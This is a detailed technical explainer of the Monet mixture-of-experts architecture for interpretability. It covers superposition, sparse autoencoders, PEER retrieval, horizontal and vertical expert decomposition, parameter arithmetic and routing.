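# Monet: a mixture of monosemantic experts with decomposed parameters

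## What problem does Monet try to solve?

Monet (Mixture of Monosemantic Experts for Transformers) is an architecture for large language models that Park, Ahn and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. It addresses a problem in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network's output from the working of its internal parts. Single neurons are the easiest parts to observe, but they seldom stand for anything a person could name. Monet replaces a standard component of the network, the feedforward layer, with 262,144 very small networks called experts, in the hope that each expert will handle one recognisable concept.

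### Neurons with several meanings

A transformer, the usual type of language model, splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. The vectors pass through a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention layer brings in information from other tokens, and a feedforward layer then processes each token separately in three steps. First, an input matrix U multiplies the token's vector x to produce a longer list of numbers, the hidden neurons. A nonlinearity σ then changes each number separately; the common choice, ReLU, turns negative values into zero. Finally, an output matrix V converts the list back to the original length, so the layer computes V σ(U x). The block adds this result to the token's vector.

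Each hidden neuron has one row of U, which determines which inputs activate it, and one column of V, which determines what it contributes when active. If every neuron responded to a single concept, a researcher could read the layer as a table of conditions and effects, and so understand a large part of the model. According to *Mixture of A Million Experts* (He, 2024), feedforward layers hold two-thirds of a transformer's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and store factual knowledge.

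A neuron in a language model rarely responds to only one concept. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes one neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to fetch a web page) and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and a neuron that responds to one concept monosemantic. We can't tell from a high value on this neuron which of the four kinds of text the model is reading, and switching the neuron off to remove Korean would also disrupt how the model handles citations.

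### The superposition hypothesis

The standard explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "written in French", and on this account the network represents it as a direction in the space of neuron values. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) was the first to demonstrate the hypothesis in detail. Its argument starts from the fact that a space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions at *almost* right angles grows exponentially with n. Using these extra directions causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, features with overlapping directions appear slightly active too. Interference stays low if the features are sparse, meaning that each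 is rarely active, because two overlapping features then seldom occur together and a nonlinearity can filter out the small errors.

For example, suppose a network stores two features in one dimension as h = f₁ − f₂, where f₁ and f₂ are the features' strengths, and a later layer reads them back as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If f₁ is 0.8 and f₂ is absent, the readings are 0.8 and 0, which are both correct. If f₁ is 0.8 and f₂ is 0.5, the readings are 0.3 and 0, which are both wrong. But if each feature occurs independently on one token in a hundred, they occur together on only one in ten thousand. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that as two features in one dimension grow sparser, a ReLU readout recovers both almost perfectly, whereas any linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

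Small networks find such arrangements through ordinary training. Elhage and colleagues trained one to fit five features of unequal importance into two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network kept only the two most important. At 80% sparsity it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) explains that when a layer stores many more features than it has neurons, the average neuron must respond to more than one feature. The paper also gives what its authors believed to be the first example of this in real language models, where several polysemantic neurons together detect a two-word phrase such as "social security".

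How much of the polysemanticity in large models comes from superposition remains an open question. Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" what to generalise from their toy networks. Shi and colleagues point out that neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, if the features have perpendicular directions that don't line up with the neurons. This matters for Monet because its remedy is to add many more units, which gives features more room but does not by itself make each unit line up with a concept.

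### Untangling features after training

The usual remedy is to train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), without changing the language model. The SAE learns to reconstruct a layer's values h, recorded over a large amount of text, each as a combination of a few features from a long list. An encoder computes one number per feature, z = σ(W h + b), and a decoder reconstructs the values as ĥ = D z + c, where each column of D is the direction of one feature. Training minimises the squared difference between h and ĥ plus a penalty that pushes most entries of z to zero. In an early example, Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* (2023) decomposed a layer of 512 neurons in a small transformer into more than 4,000 features, or about eight per neuron.

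The rebuilt vector ĥ only approximates h, and the difference e = h − ĥ is the reconstruction error. If the researcher feeds ĥ to the later layers in place of h, the error passes through the rest of the model and reduces its accuracy. This is Park and colleagues' main argument against SAEs. They add that the SAE is trained on different text than the language model was, so features important to the model are likely to get less weight. They also say that studies that use SAE features to steer a model often neglect the effect on its other abilities.

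*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), describes an edit that partly answers this objection. The researcher changes the feature values from z to z′ and adds only the decoded change to the original vector h, which gives h + D(z′ − z). The later layers then still receive everything the SAE failed to capture. The damage from reconstruction therefore comes from one way of using an SAE, and a fair comparison between SAEs and another method has to account for which edit the researchers made.

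Even with this fix, a deeper problem remains. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that the SAE training objective covers reconstruction and sparsity, but not recovery of the model's own structure. An SAE feature can have a sensible label, and even be useful for steering, without being something the model computes with. Building the sparse units into the model avoids at least this problem, because the model then computes with them.

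### Mixtures of experts

Mixture-of-experts layers already offered a way to build sparse units into a language model. Such a layer holds several feedforward networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Expert number i computes Eᵢ(x) = Vᵢ σ(Uᵢ x), the same formula as before with its own matrices. A router keeps a vector wᵢ for each expert and scores the expert by taking the dot product of wᵢ and the token's vector x. Top-k selection keeps the k experts with the highest scores, and a softmax function converts those scores into positive weights that add up to one, called the routing scores gᵢ. The layer's output is the sum of the chosen experts' outputs, weighted by their routing scores. Engineers adopted this design to save computation, since a model can have many parameters but use only a fraction of them for each token.

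Mixture-of-experts layers also appeal to interpretability researchers because each expert runs on only some tokens, and those tokens hint at what it does. The hint is weak when there are few experts. Conventional layers have roughly 8 to 128, each often as large as a whole ordinary feedforward layer. Mixtral-8x7B sends each token to a quarter of its experts, and Qwen3-30B-A3B to about 6%. Even in Qwen's case, an average expert handles about one token in sixteen, and no single concept accounts for that much text. Each expert therefore handles a mix of topics, which Park and colleagues call knowledge hybridity.

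Later evidence complicates that picture. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) compared twelve mixture-of-experts and dense models on 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of LaTeX or program code. The study searched for the few hidden neurons that best predicted each concept. A single neuron inside an expert often did nearly as well as a larger group, while single neurons in dense models did much worse. The advantage grew as the router used a smaller share of the experts. It also held between OLMoE-1B-7B, which uses about one billion parameters per token, and the dense OLMo-7B, which uses seven times as many. But the study tested each expert only on tokens the router had sent to it, so the scores reflect the router's sorting as well as the neurons.

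Herbst and colleagues then looked at whole experts and found that they specialize in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX. They found no experts for a broad field such as biology. An ordinary expert is thus a "mixed bag" in its subject matter but not in what it does. This is encouraging for Monet because it supports the idea that sparser routing gives cleaner units, but it is still unclear whether experts will specialize in the concepts a person wants to remove.

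### How PEER searches a million experts

If a few large experts are too coarse, the natural step is to use very many small ones, but then the router would have to score every expert for every token. PEER (parameter efficient expert retrieval) is a layer that He designed at Google DeepMind to avoid this, and Monet borrows its central idea. A PEER layer has 1,048,576 experts, each with a single hidden neuron.

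The experts sit on a grid of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, and each row and column has a short vector called its key. The layer computes a query vector from the token and splits it in half. Multiplying the first half by each row key gives a score for each row, and multiplying the second half by each column key gives a score for each column. The score of the expert at row i and column j is the sum of its row and column scores.

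Because the total is a sum, the k best experts must lie where the k best rows cross the k best columns. If an expert lay outside the k best rows, each of those rows would contain an expert in the same column with a higher total, so it could not be among the k best. The layer therefore has only k² crossings to check. With k = 16, it scores 2,048 rows and columns and then compares 256 candidates, instead of scoring over a million experts directly. This technique, known as product-key retrieval, comes from earlier work on large memory layers.

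PEER runs eight such searches, called heads, per token, each with its own query, and adds up the results. With sixteen experts per head, a token uses 128 single-neuron experts, so in effect the layer assembles a small feedforward network for each token from a shared pool of experts. At the larger of two training budgets, a model with one PEER layer in its middle block reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, lower being better) of 16.45 on held-out web text, against 17.12 for a model with a conventional mixture-of-experts layer and 18.31 for a dense model. Those experiments concern efficiency and do not establish whether the million experts are interpretable to humans. Park and colleagues also see two shortcomings in PEER: it occupied only one layer of the model, and its memory use grows in proportion to the number of experts. The first was a choice of experiment, since a PEER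 layer can replace any feedforward layer.

### What Monet proposes

Monet proposes training the sparse units as part of the language model from the start, in every layer, and using enough of them that they can specialise. An SAE learns its features from a finished model, whereas Monet's 262,144 experts per layer learn while the model learns to predict text. The experts replace the feedforward layer, so there is no reconstruction error. An earlier attempt to build in interpretability during training gives some reason for caution. According to the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a nonlinearity called the softmax linear unit increased the number of monosemantic neurons but made the remaining neurons harder to interpret. A model can predict text well without dividing its knowledge along lines that people recognise, so whether Monet's experts do this has to be checked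 in the trained model.

Park and colleagues make three headline claims for the design, each of which needs testing:

- **Memory.** The number of parameters grows with the square root of the number of experts. Four times as many experts of the same size would then need only twice the parameters (arithmetic).
- **Concept-specific experts.** Individual experts are monosemantic, and different groups of experts hold mutually exclusive knowledge.
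- **Removal of knowledge.** Switching off the experts tied to an academic subject, a programming language or toxic text takes away that ability "without degrading general performance". Testing this takes two measurements, the loss in the chosen area and the loss everywhere else.

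## How are 262,144 experts built from 1,024 shared pieces?

Monet aims to have very many experts, like PEER, but without storing each one separately. A PEER expert has a single hidden neuron, so it consists of one input vector and one output vector, each as long as the token's vector. In a model whose token vectors have 2,048 numbers, one expert takes 4,096 parameters, a layer of 1,048,576 experts takes about 4.3 billion, and 24 such layers take 103 billion. Park and colleagues present this as PEER's memory bottleneck, since the language model in their example uses only 1.3 billion parameters for each token.

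The 103 billion is a projection, because He put a PEER layer in only one block of each model. He also argues that stored parameters are less of a burden than their number suggests, because hardware needs one copy of them however many tokens it processes at once, whereas the memory for active parameters grows with the number of tokens. But at two bytes each, one copy of 103 billion parameters takes about 206 gigabytes, for a model that would otherwise need less than 3 gigabytes (arithmetic).

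Monet builds each expert from two stored halves. Each layer has 512 pieces of one kind and 512 of another, and any piece of the first kind can join any piece of the second, which gives 512 × 512 = 262,144 experts. Park and colleagues call this product key *composition*, in contrast to PEER's product key *retrieval* of complete experts. They tried two ways of splitting an expert.

### Horizontal decomposition

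Horizontal decomposition (HD) cuts an expert between its input matrix U and its output matrix V. One piece is an input half, which turns the token's vector into a few hidden values, and the other is an output half, which turns hidden values into an output. The expert that joins input half i to output half j computes

Eᵢⱼ(x) = Vⱼ σ(Uᵢ x + b¹ᵢ) + b²ⱼ

Here b¹ᵢ and b²ⱼ are biases, lists of numbers that the expert adds whatever the token is. In the 1.4-billion-parameter Monet, each expert has 16 hidden neurons, so Uᵢ has 16 rows of 2,048 numbers and Vⱼ has 16 columns of 2,048 numbers. In these models, σ is squared ReLU, which squares the output of ReLU.

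A toy layer with three input halves and three output halves shows how this works. Suppose that a token's vector has two numbers, x = (2, 1), that each expert has one hidden neuron, that σ is plain ReLU and that all biases are zero. Let the input halves be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Their hidden values for this token are 2, 1 and 3. Let the output halves be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1). Each expert multiplies its output half by the hidden value from its input half, so the layer has nine experts with these outputs:

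| | Output half 1: (1, 0) | Output half 2: (0, 1) | Output half 3: (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input half 1, hidden value 2 | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (2, −2) |
| Input half 2, hidden value 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, −1) |
| Input half 3, hidden value 3 | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | (3, −3) |

The six pieces hold 12 numbers in total, while nine separate experts would need 36. Adding a fourth piece of each kind would increase the number of experts from nine to sixteen. In the full-sized layer, one more piece of each kind would add 1,025 experts (513² − 512²).

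The saving comes from sharing halves, so the nine experts can't vary independently. If we know experts (1, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 1), we also know expert (2, 2), because those three contain both of its halves.

Each expert's number in the paper identifies a pair of pieces, one of each kind. In the code that Park and colleagues released, the number is 512 × i + j, where i and j are the numbers of the first and second pieces, counted from zero. If the paper follows the same order, Expert 147,040, one of its illustrated examples, joins piece 287 of the first kind to piece 96 of the second, since 512 × 287 + 96 = 147,040.

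### Vertical decomposition

Vertical decomposition (VD) cuts the expert lengthwise, so that each piece has some input weights and some output weights. The left piece i computes the first half of the hidden values and writes the first half of the output. The right piece j computes the second half of the hidden values and writes the second half of the output. In block form, with a semicolon starting a new row, the expert is

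Eᵢⱼ(x) = [V¹¹ᵢ V¹²ᵢ ; V²¹ⱼ V²²ⱼ] σ([U¹ᵢ ; U²ⱼ] x + [b¹¹ᵢ ; b²¹ⱼ]) + [b¹²ᵢ ; b²²ⱼ]

These are the weights in the 1.4B model, without the biases:

| Weights | Size | Piece | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| U¹ᵢ | 8 × 2,048 | left, i | computes hidden values 1–8 from the whole token vector |
| U²ⱼ | 8 × 2,048 | right, j | computes hidden values 9–16 from the whole token vector |
| V¹¹ᵢ | 1,024 × 8 | left, i | carries hidden values 1–8 to output numbers 1–1,024 |
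| V¹²ᵢ | 1,024 × 8 | left, i | carries hidden values 9–16 to output numbers 1–1,024 |
| V²¹ⱼ | 1,024 × 8 | right, j | carries hidden values 1–8 to output numbers 1,025–2,048 |
| V²²ⱼ | 1,024 × 8 | right, j | carries hidden values 9–16 to output numbers 1,025–2,048 |

Every weight belongs to a single piece, so none depends on both i and j. Some of the results do, as we can see by multiplying out the blocks:

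- Output numbers 1–1,024: V¹¹ᵢ σ(U¹ᵢ x + b¹¹ᵢ) + V¹²ᵢ σ(U²ⱼ x + b²¹ⱼ) + b¹²ᵢ
- Output numbers 1,025–2,048: V²¹ⱼ σ(U¹ᵢ x + b¹¹ᵢ) + V²²ⱼ σ(U²ⱼ x + b²¹ⱼ) + b²²ⱼ

The V¹¹ term depends only on i, and the V²² term only on j. The V¹² and V²¹ terms depend on both, because each applies the output weights of one piece to the hidden values of the other. Park and colleagues call the terms that stay within a piece "straightflow" and the terms that mix two pieces "crossflow".

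The crossflow terms make the pair a single expert. Without them, the left and right pieces would be two eight-neuron networks, each writing to its own half of the output and unaffected by the other.

For example, take x = (2, 1) again, with two hidden neurons per expert, plain ReLU and no biases. Let the left piece have input weights (1, 0) and output weights 1 and 2, and the right piece input weights (0, 1) and output weights 3 and 1. The hidden values are 2 and 1. The left piece's output weights give the first output number, 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4, and the right piece's give the second, 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7. If we replace the right piece with one that has input weights (1, 1) and output weights 0 and 1, the second hidden value rises to 3. The first output number then rises from 4 to 8, even though the left piece has not changed.

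In HD, one piece reads the token and the other writes the output, while in VD each piece does part of both.

### Counting the parameters of the 1.4B model

We can count the parameters of an HD layer from the sizes above (all arithmetic):

- The input halves hold 512 × 16 × 2,048 = 16,777,216 weights.
- The output halves hold 512 × 2,048 × 16 = 16,777,216 weights.
- The biases add 512 × 16 + 512 × 2,048 = 1,056,768 parameters.

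The total is 34,611,200 parameters per layer, of which about 33.6 million are weights. A VD layer has the same number, since it divides the same 16 hidden neurons and 2,048 output numbers differently between its pieces.

Storing the 262,144 experts separately would take 2 × 16 × 2,048 = 65,536 weights per expert, or about 17.2 billion per layer (17.7 billion with biases). Sharing cuts the storage by a factor of 512 because each piece appears in 512 experts. The layer also avoids constructing every expert when it runs, because Park and colleagues rearrange the sum over experts so that the layer computes each piece once.

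The 17.2 billion figure overstates the saving relative to PEER because it is based on 16 hidden neurons per stored expert. At the same width, PEER with 262,144 one-neuron experts would need about 1.07 billion weights per layer (calculated here), about 32 times as many as Monet's layer.

Over 24 layers, the pieces total about 831 million parameters. The whole model has 1.465 billion, compared with 1.345 billion for the dense baseline, the LLaMA-style model that Park and colleagues trained for comparison. Most of the difference comes from the routers that score the pieces. Monet has six routers, one for every four consecutive layers. A variant with a router in each of the 24 layers has 1.767 billion parameters, so the 18 extra routers add 302 million, which works out to about 16.8 million each. At that size, Monet's six routers have about 101 million parameters, leaving about 533 million for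 attention, token embeddings and the rest.

The figure of 16.8 million is twice the 8.4 million that the paper's formula gives for eight heads, each with two sets of 512 keys of 1,024 numbers. This is probably because the routers compare each key with the whole token vector, rather than half of it as in the equations, but the totals alone can't confirm that explanation.

### More combinations with the same capacity

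The 512 input halves contain 512 × 16 = 8,192 hidden neurons in total. An ordinary feedforward layer usually has four times as many hidden neurons as the model's width, which is also 8,192 at width 2,048. Its two matrices hold 2 × 8,192 × 2,048 = 33,554,432 weights, the same number as all the pieces of a Monet layer.

To see how the two layers are related, cut an ordinary layer's hidden neurons into 512 blocks of 16. Block i has its own rows of the input matrix, Uᵢ, and its own columns of the output matrix, Vᵢ. Leaving biases aside, the layer computes

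V σ(U x) = V₁ σ(U₁ x) + V₂ σ(U₂ x) + … + V₅₁₂ σ(U₅₁₂ x)

Each term is an HD expert whose two halves have the same number. An ordinary layer is therefore the diagonal of the grid of experts, 512 out of 262,144. Monet forms the other 261,632 from the same weights by multiplying the hidden values of one block by the output columns of another. Unlike an ordinary layer, it also weights the experts differently for each token.

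The forum post *Monet: Mixture of Monosemantic Experts for Transformers Explained*, by a reader not involved in the research, describes an HD layer as a standard feedforward layer with forced sparsity and a "reshuffling" of the hidden layer. With four pieces of each kind and two neurons per piece, expert (1, 3) activates hidden neurons 1 and 2, moves their values to positions 5 and 6, and passes them through the output weights for those positions. The post concludes that Monet restructures a standard layer to encourage specialised parts while keeping its total capacity, whereas a conventional mixture of experts adds capacity by adding full-sized networks.

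The number 262,144 reflects how finely the layer is divided and is a poor guide to how much it can store. If the layer keeps its 8,192 hidden neurons but is divided into thinner pieces, 8 neurons per expert gives 1,024 pieces of each kind and 1,048,576 experts, while one neuron per expert gives 67 million experts. The number of weights is the same in every case, although the number of output biases grows with the number of pieces (arithmetic).

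Here is what the same budget of 33.6 million weights could buy (arithmetic):

- 512 independent experts of 16 neurons each;
- 8,192 independent experts of one neuron each, as in PEER;
- 262,144 Monet experts of 16 neurons each, which share all their weights with other experts.

In one of He's experiments with PEER, perplexity fell from 23.47 with about 16,000 experts to 21.47 with 262,144 and 20.64 with about a million, while the number of active experts stayed fixed. But every PEER expert has its own weights, so the larger pools also had more parameters, and we can't tell how much of the improvement came from having more experts. Monet increases the number of experts without the extra parameters, so there is no reason to expect the same gain in prediction. It might gain finer specialisation instead.

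### How little one expert can do

A Monet expert is low-rank, so it uses only a few directions of the token's vector. If we ignore the nonlinearity, expert (i, j) multiplies that vector by the 2,048 × 2,048 matrix Vⱼ Uᵢ. The matrix's rank, which is the number of independent directions it can produce, is at most 16 because everything passes through 16 hidden values.

The nonlinearity doesn't remove this limit. The expert responds only to the 16 input directions given by the rows of Uᵢ, so a change to the token's vector at right angles to all of them doesn't affect its output. That output is always a combination of the 16 columns of Vⱼ, plus the constant b²ⱼ. Sixteen is less than 1% of the vector's 2,048 dimensions. A PEER expert is narrower still, with one direction in and one out. An expert with 8,192 hidden neurons doesn't have this restriction.

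The limit applies to VD experts too, but each of the 262,144 can have its own set of output directions, because the VD output matrix combines blocks from both pieces. In HD, an expert's 16 output directions depend only on j, so the layer has 512 sets of them, and the 512 experts that share an output half all write to the same small space.

Low rank restricts each expert but not the whole layer. The output halves have 8,192 columns in total, enough to span all 2,048 dimensions, and the layer sums several experts for each token. The restriction makes specialisation more plausible, because an expert with 16 output directions has little room for a broad field of knowledge. But it doesn't require those directions to belong to a single concept.

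### How storage grows with the number of experts

For N experts with m hidden neurons each, in a model of width d, the three designs compare as follows. H is the number of routing heads and k is the number of experts that PEER selects per head. The storage formulas leave out biases, and the figures are for 262,144 experts at width 2,048 (arithmetic):

| Design | Expert weights per layer | At 262,144 experts | Work to score the experts for one token |
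|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mixture, m = 16 | 2Nmd | 17.2 billion | N × d |
| PEER, m = 1 | 2Nd | 1.07 billion | (√N + k²) × H × d |
| Monet, m = 16 | 2√N × md | 33.6 million | √N × H × d |

PEER's grid of keys reduces only the work of scoring experts, while Monet also applies the grid to the stored weights. Monet also drops the k² term because it uses every crossing of its chosen rows and columns instead of searching for the best ones.

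Only the parameters in the pieces and routers grow with the square root of the number of experts, and only if the width and the neurons per expert stay fixed. Park and colleagues claim this growth for total parameters, but the attention layers and token embeddings don't depend on the number of experts. Raising the 1.4B model to 1,048,576 experts per layer would double its pieces and routers, for a calculated total of about 2.4 billion parameters. It would also double the neurons in the hidden layer, so the model would gain capacity as well as more combinations of pieces.

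The square-root law follows from the formula, but whether more experts make a model more interpretable has to be tested by experiment. The published models can't be used to test this because they all have 262,144 experts per layer.

### The three model sizes

Park and colleagues trained Monet at three sizes, which differ in width, depth and the size of each expert. The last two columns are arithmetic from the others, and the piece parameters include biases:

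| Model | Layers | Width | Attention heads | Hidden neurons per expert | Routing heads | Hidden neurons per layer | Piece parameters per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 850M | 24 | 1,536 | 12 | 12 | 6 | 6,144 | 19.7 million |
| 1.4B | 24 | 2,048 | 16 | 16 | 8 | 8,192 | 34.6 million |
| 4.1B | 32 | 3,072 | 24 | 24 | 12 | 12,288 | 77.1 million |

Each model's hidden layer is four times the model's width, as in an ordinary transformer, and each expert covers at most 1 in 128 of the hidden dimensions. Larger models therefore have wider experts but the same number of them. An expert in the 4.1B model has 147,456 weights, four times as many as in the 850M model (calculated).

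All three sizes come in HD and VD versions, trained on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web text. The dense baselines, with 770 million, 1.3 billion and 3.8 billion parameters, were trained on the same data. CodeMonet, a 1.4-billion-parameter model, was trained on 100 billion tokens of code in about 86 programming languages. The CodeMonet that Park and colleagues released uses VD, as do their chat model and VisionMonet, which also accepts images.

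## How does a token reach its experts, and how is the layer trained?

For each token, a router in a Monet layer scores the 512 pieces of each kind instead of scoring all 262,144 experts directly. The scores of an expert's two pieces determine its weight, which is how much the expert contributes.

### Scoring the pieces

Take one token in an HD layer of the 1.4B model. The router has eight heads, and each head holds a key for every piece, 512 for the input halves and 512 for the output halves. The head computes the dot product of each key with the token's vector, which gives 1,024 raw scores. It discards the low scores and applies a softmax to the rest, separately on the two sides. The weights of the remaining input halves then add up to one, as do those of the remaining output halves. In head h, expert (i, j) gets the product of its two pieces' weights as its routing score:

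gₕᵢⱼ = g¹ₕᵢ × g²ₕⱼ

The earlier toy layer shows how this works. For the token x = (2, 1), its three input halves had hidden values 2, 1 and 3, and its three output halves were (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1). Suppose that one head discards input half 2 and output half 1. If the raw scores of input halves 1 and 3 are 2.0 and 1.15, the softmax turns them into weights of 0.7 and 0.3. If the raw scores of output halves 2 and 3 are 1.4 and 1.0, their weights are 0.6 and 0.4. Four experts then have a routing score above zero:

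| Expert | Routing score | Output | Weighted output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | (0, 2) | (0, 0.84) |
| (1, 3) | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | (2, −2) | (0.56, −0.56) |
| (3, 2) | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | (0, 3) | (0, 0.54) |
| (3, 3) | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | (3, −3) | (0.36, −0.36) |
| Sum | 1.00 | | (0.92, 0.46) |

This head can't use experts (1, 2) and (3, 3) without also using (1, 3) and (3, 2). A layer needs several heads to choose unrelated pairs, because each head can pick its own.

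The routing scores in each head sum to one, so the total weight across the eight heads is eight. An expert can receive weight from several heads. In one of Park and colleagues' examples, an expert has a score of 104% for a token. This is probably a sum over heads, since a single head can't give more than 100%.

The released code confirms the explanation suggested earlier for the 16.8 million parameters per router. Both sides compare their keys with the whole token vector, so the keys take 2 × 8 × 512 × 2,048 = 16,777,216 parameters.

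### A cut-off instead of sorting

The published equations use top-k to select pieces, but top-k requires sorting, which is inefficient on the chips that train language models. Park and colleagues instead use batch normalisation, a standard technique that rescales values by the mean and standard deviation of the current batch of text.

In the released code, each head has one mean and one standard deviation per side, computed over all tokens and all 512 pieces. With the default settings, a piece stays in if its raw score is at least 1.534 standard deviations above the mean. If the scores follow a bell curve, 6.25% pass, or 32 of the 512 pieces. The cut-off approximates a top-32 selection without comparing the pieces with one another.

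The code targets an average of 32 pieces, but a single token can keep more or fewer. If none of a token's scores reaches the cut-off, the code lowers the cut-off to the token's highest score, so each side always keeps at least one piece. Keeping 32 pieces on each side would give some weight to 1,024 experts per head, though far fewer get a substantial share.

During training, the layer computes the statistics from the batch, so the other texts in the batch slightly affect which pieces a token keeps. The layer also stores running averages of these statistics and uses them after training, so a token's routing then depends only on its own vector. Park and colleagues took the idea from BatchTopK, a kind of SAE that keeps the strongest activations across a whole batch, so the number kept can vary from token to token.

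### Reordering the sum

If we write out the layer expert by expert, the output is

Σₕ Σᵢ Σⱼ ĝ¹ₕᵢ ĝ²ₕⱼ (Vⱼ aᵢ + b²ⱼ), where aᵢ = σ(Uᵢ x + b¹ᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the list of 16 hidden values from input half i, and the hat on ĝ means that discarded pieces have a weight of zero. With eight heads, the sum has 2,097,152 terms, far too many to compute one at a time for every token. Three observations make it manageable:

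- The hidden values aᵢ don't depend on the head or the output half, so the layer needs to compute them only once.
- The output weights Vⱼ don't depend on the head or the input half, so the layer can apply them once, after the other sums.
- In the bias term, the weights ĝ¹ₕᵢ add up to one over i, so they drop out.

The same output is therefore

Σⱼ Vⱼ ( Σₕ ĝ²ₕⱼ ( Σᵢ ĝ¹ₕᵢ aᵢ ) ) + Σⱼ b²ⱼ Σₕ ĝ²ₕⱼ

The appendix to the paper implements this formula in four lines of code. They use a function called einsum, which multiplies arrays and adds up the results over every index that is missing to the right of the arrow. The indices are b for the text within the batch, t for the token, i for the input half, j for the output half, h for the head, m for the hidden neuron and d for the output number. These are the steps in the 1.4B model, slightly abbreviated:

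| Code | Result | Numbers per token |
|---|---|---|
| `relu(u(x)) ** 2` | the hidden values aᵢ of all input halves | 512 × 16 = 8,192 |
| `einsum("btim,bthi->bthm")` | for each head, the weighted sum of the hidden values, sₕ | 8 × 16 = 128 |
| `einsum("bthm,bthj->btjm")` | for each output half, the weighted sum over the heads | 512 × 16 = 8,192 |
| `v(x) + einsum("bthj,jd->btd")` | all output halves applied and added up, plus the biases | 2,048 |

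The first and last lines together require the same computation as an ordinary feedforward layer with 8,192 hidden neurons, and the layer does all of it for every token. Each head discards about 94% of the pieces on each side, but only after the layer has computed the input halves, and the last line still multiplies by the output halves whose weight is zero. Monet's sparsity therefore saves no computation, and the routers add some. Park and colleagues call this approach dense routing. Conventional mixture-of-experts models place their experts on different chips and send each token only to the experts it needs, which Park and colleagues consider impractical with 262,144 experts.

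A piece that no head has chosen for a token contributes nothing to the output, so training on that token doesn't change the piece's weights. Each piece therefore learns only from the tokens that the routers assign to it, which allows pieces and experts to specialise.

The shortcut works only if every expert's routing score is a product of two piece weights. If a researcher sets one expert's score to zero and leaves the 1,022 experts that share a piece with it unchanged, the scores no longer factor this way. Inspecting individual experts also requires the full grid of scores. Park and colleagues' example code computes this grid for the phrase "City and County of San Francisco" (seven tokens, including a start marker). It multiplies the two sets of weights into 7 × 8 × 262,144 routing scores, about 14.7 million, whereas the layer itself uses only 7 × 8 × 1,024 = 57,344 weights.

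### The 128-number bottleneck

The second line of the code reduces 8,192 hidden values to 128. We can see what this means by grouping the sum by head. Leaving out the biases, head h contributes

(Σⱼ ĝ²ₕⱼ Vⱼ) sₕ

The first factor is a weighted average of the head's selected output halves, and sₕ is a weighted average of the hidden values from its selected input halves. Each head therefore behaves like a single network with 16 hidden neurons, built for each token from these averages. In the toy example, the average hidden value is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 = 2.3, and the average output weights are 0.6 × (0, 1) + 0.4 × (1, −1) = (0.4, 0.2). Their product is (0.92, 0.46), the same as the sum over the four experts.

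Blending loses information because each head adds its chosen input halves together slot by slot. For example, the third hidden neuron of every chosen input half is added into the third of the head's 16 slots. If two input halves are active together, the output side receives only their sum and can't treat them differently. This resembles the interference that superposition causes, but here it happens because experts share halves.

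The token affects the output through the choice of output halves as well as through the 128 numbers. But once the router has fixed the weights, the output of an HD layer, biases aside, can vary in at most 128 of the 2,048 dimensions. In an ordinary layer, each of the 8,192 hidden values has its own output column. PEER's 128 single-neuron experts per token also give 128 hidden values, but each has its own output vector instead of sharing a slot.

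### How vertical decomposition avoids the bottleneck

In a VD layer, the bottleneck affects only the crossflow terms, which mix two pieces. For the straightflow terms of the left pieces, the reordered sum is

Σᵢ ( Σₕ ĝ¹ₕᵢ ) V¹¹ᵢ σ(U¹ᵢ x + b¹¹ᵢ)

Here the layer adds up the weights that the eight heads give to a piece and multiplies the piece's contribution by the total. Each chosen piece sends its eight hidden values directly to its own output weights, without blending them with the values of other pieces. The right pieces work the same way.

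The crossflow terms need the same two-step sum as HD, with a bottleneck of eight numbers per head in each direction. With two directions and eight heads, that makes 2 × 8 × 8 = 128 numbers. A VD layer therefore passes on as many blended numbers as an HD layer, plus the unblended values of all the chosen pieces.

This may explain why VD is more accurate. Averaged over eight benchmarks, with five solved examples in each prompt, the 1.4B VD model scored 51.0% and the HD model 48.7%. The two variants have the same number of weights, so extra capacity can't be the reason. But the bottleneck explanation is an inference from the equations, and the results across model sizes give it little support. The HD bottleneck widens from 72 numbers in the 850M model to 288 in the 4.1B model, or from 4.7% to 9.4% of the model's width. If the bottleneck alone caused the gap, we might expect VD's lead to shrink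 steadily as the models grow, but subtracting the average scores gives leads of 1.9 points at 850M, 2.3 at 1.4B and 1.5 at 4.1B.

If the explanation is right, a VD layer's advantage comes from its straightflow terms, which consist of 1,024 separate pieces rather than pairs. That counts somewhat against the idea of 262,144 distinct experts.

### One set of routing scores for four layers

Each Monet router serves a routing group of four layers. It computes the weights in the first layer, and the other three reuse them with their own pieces.

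An expert number therefore refers to four small networks. Expert 147,040 in group 5 of the 1.4B model, for example, consists of one network in each of layers 17 to 20. The four have different weights but always switch on together because they share one routing score. Counted layer by layer, the model has 24 × 262,144 = 6,291,456 experts, but it has only 1,572,864 separate routing scores per head (arithmetic).

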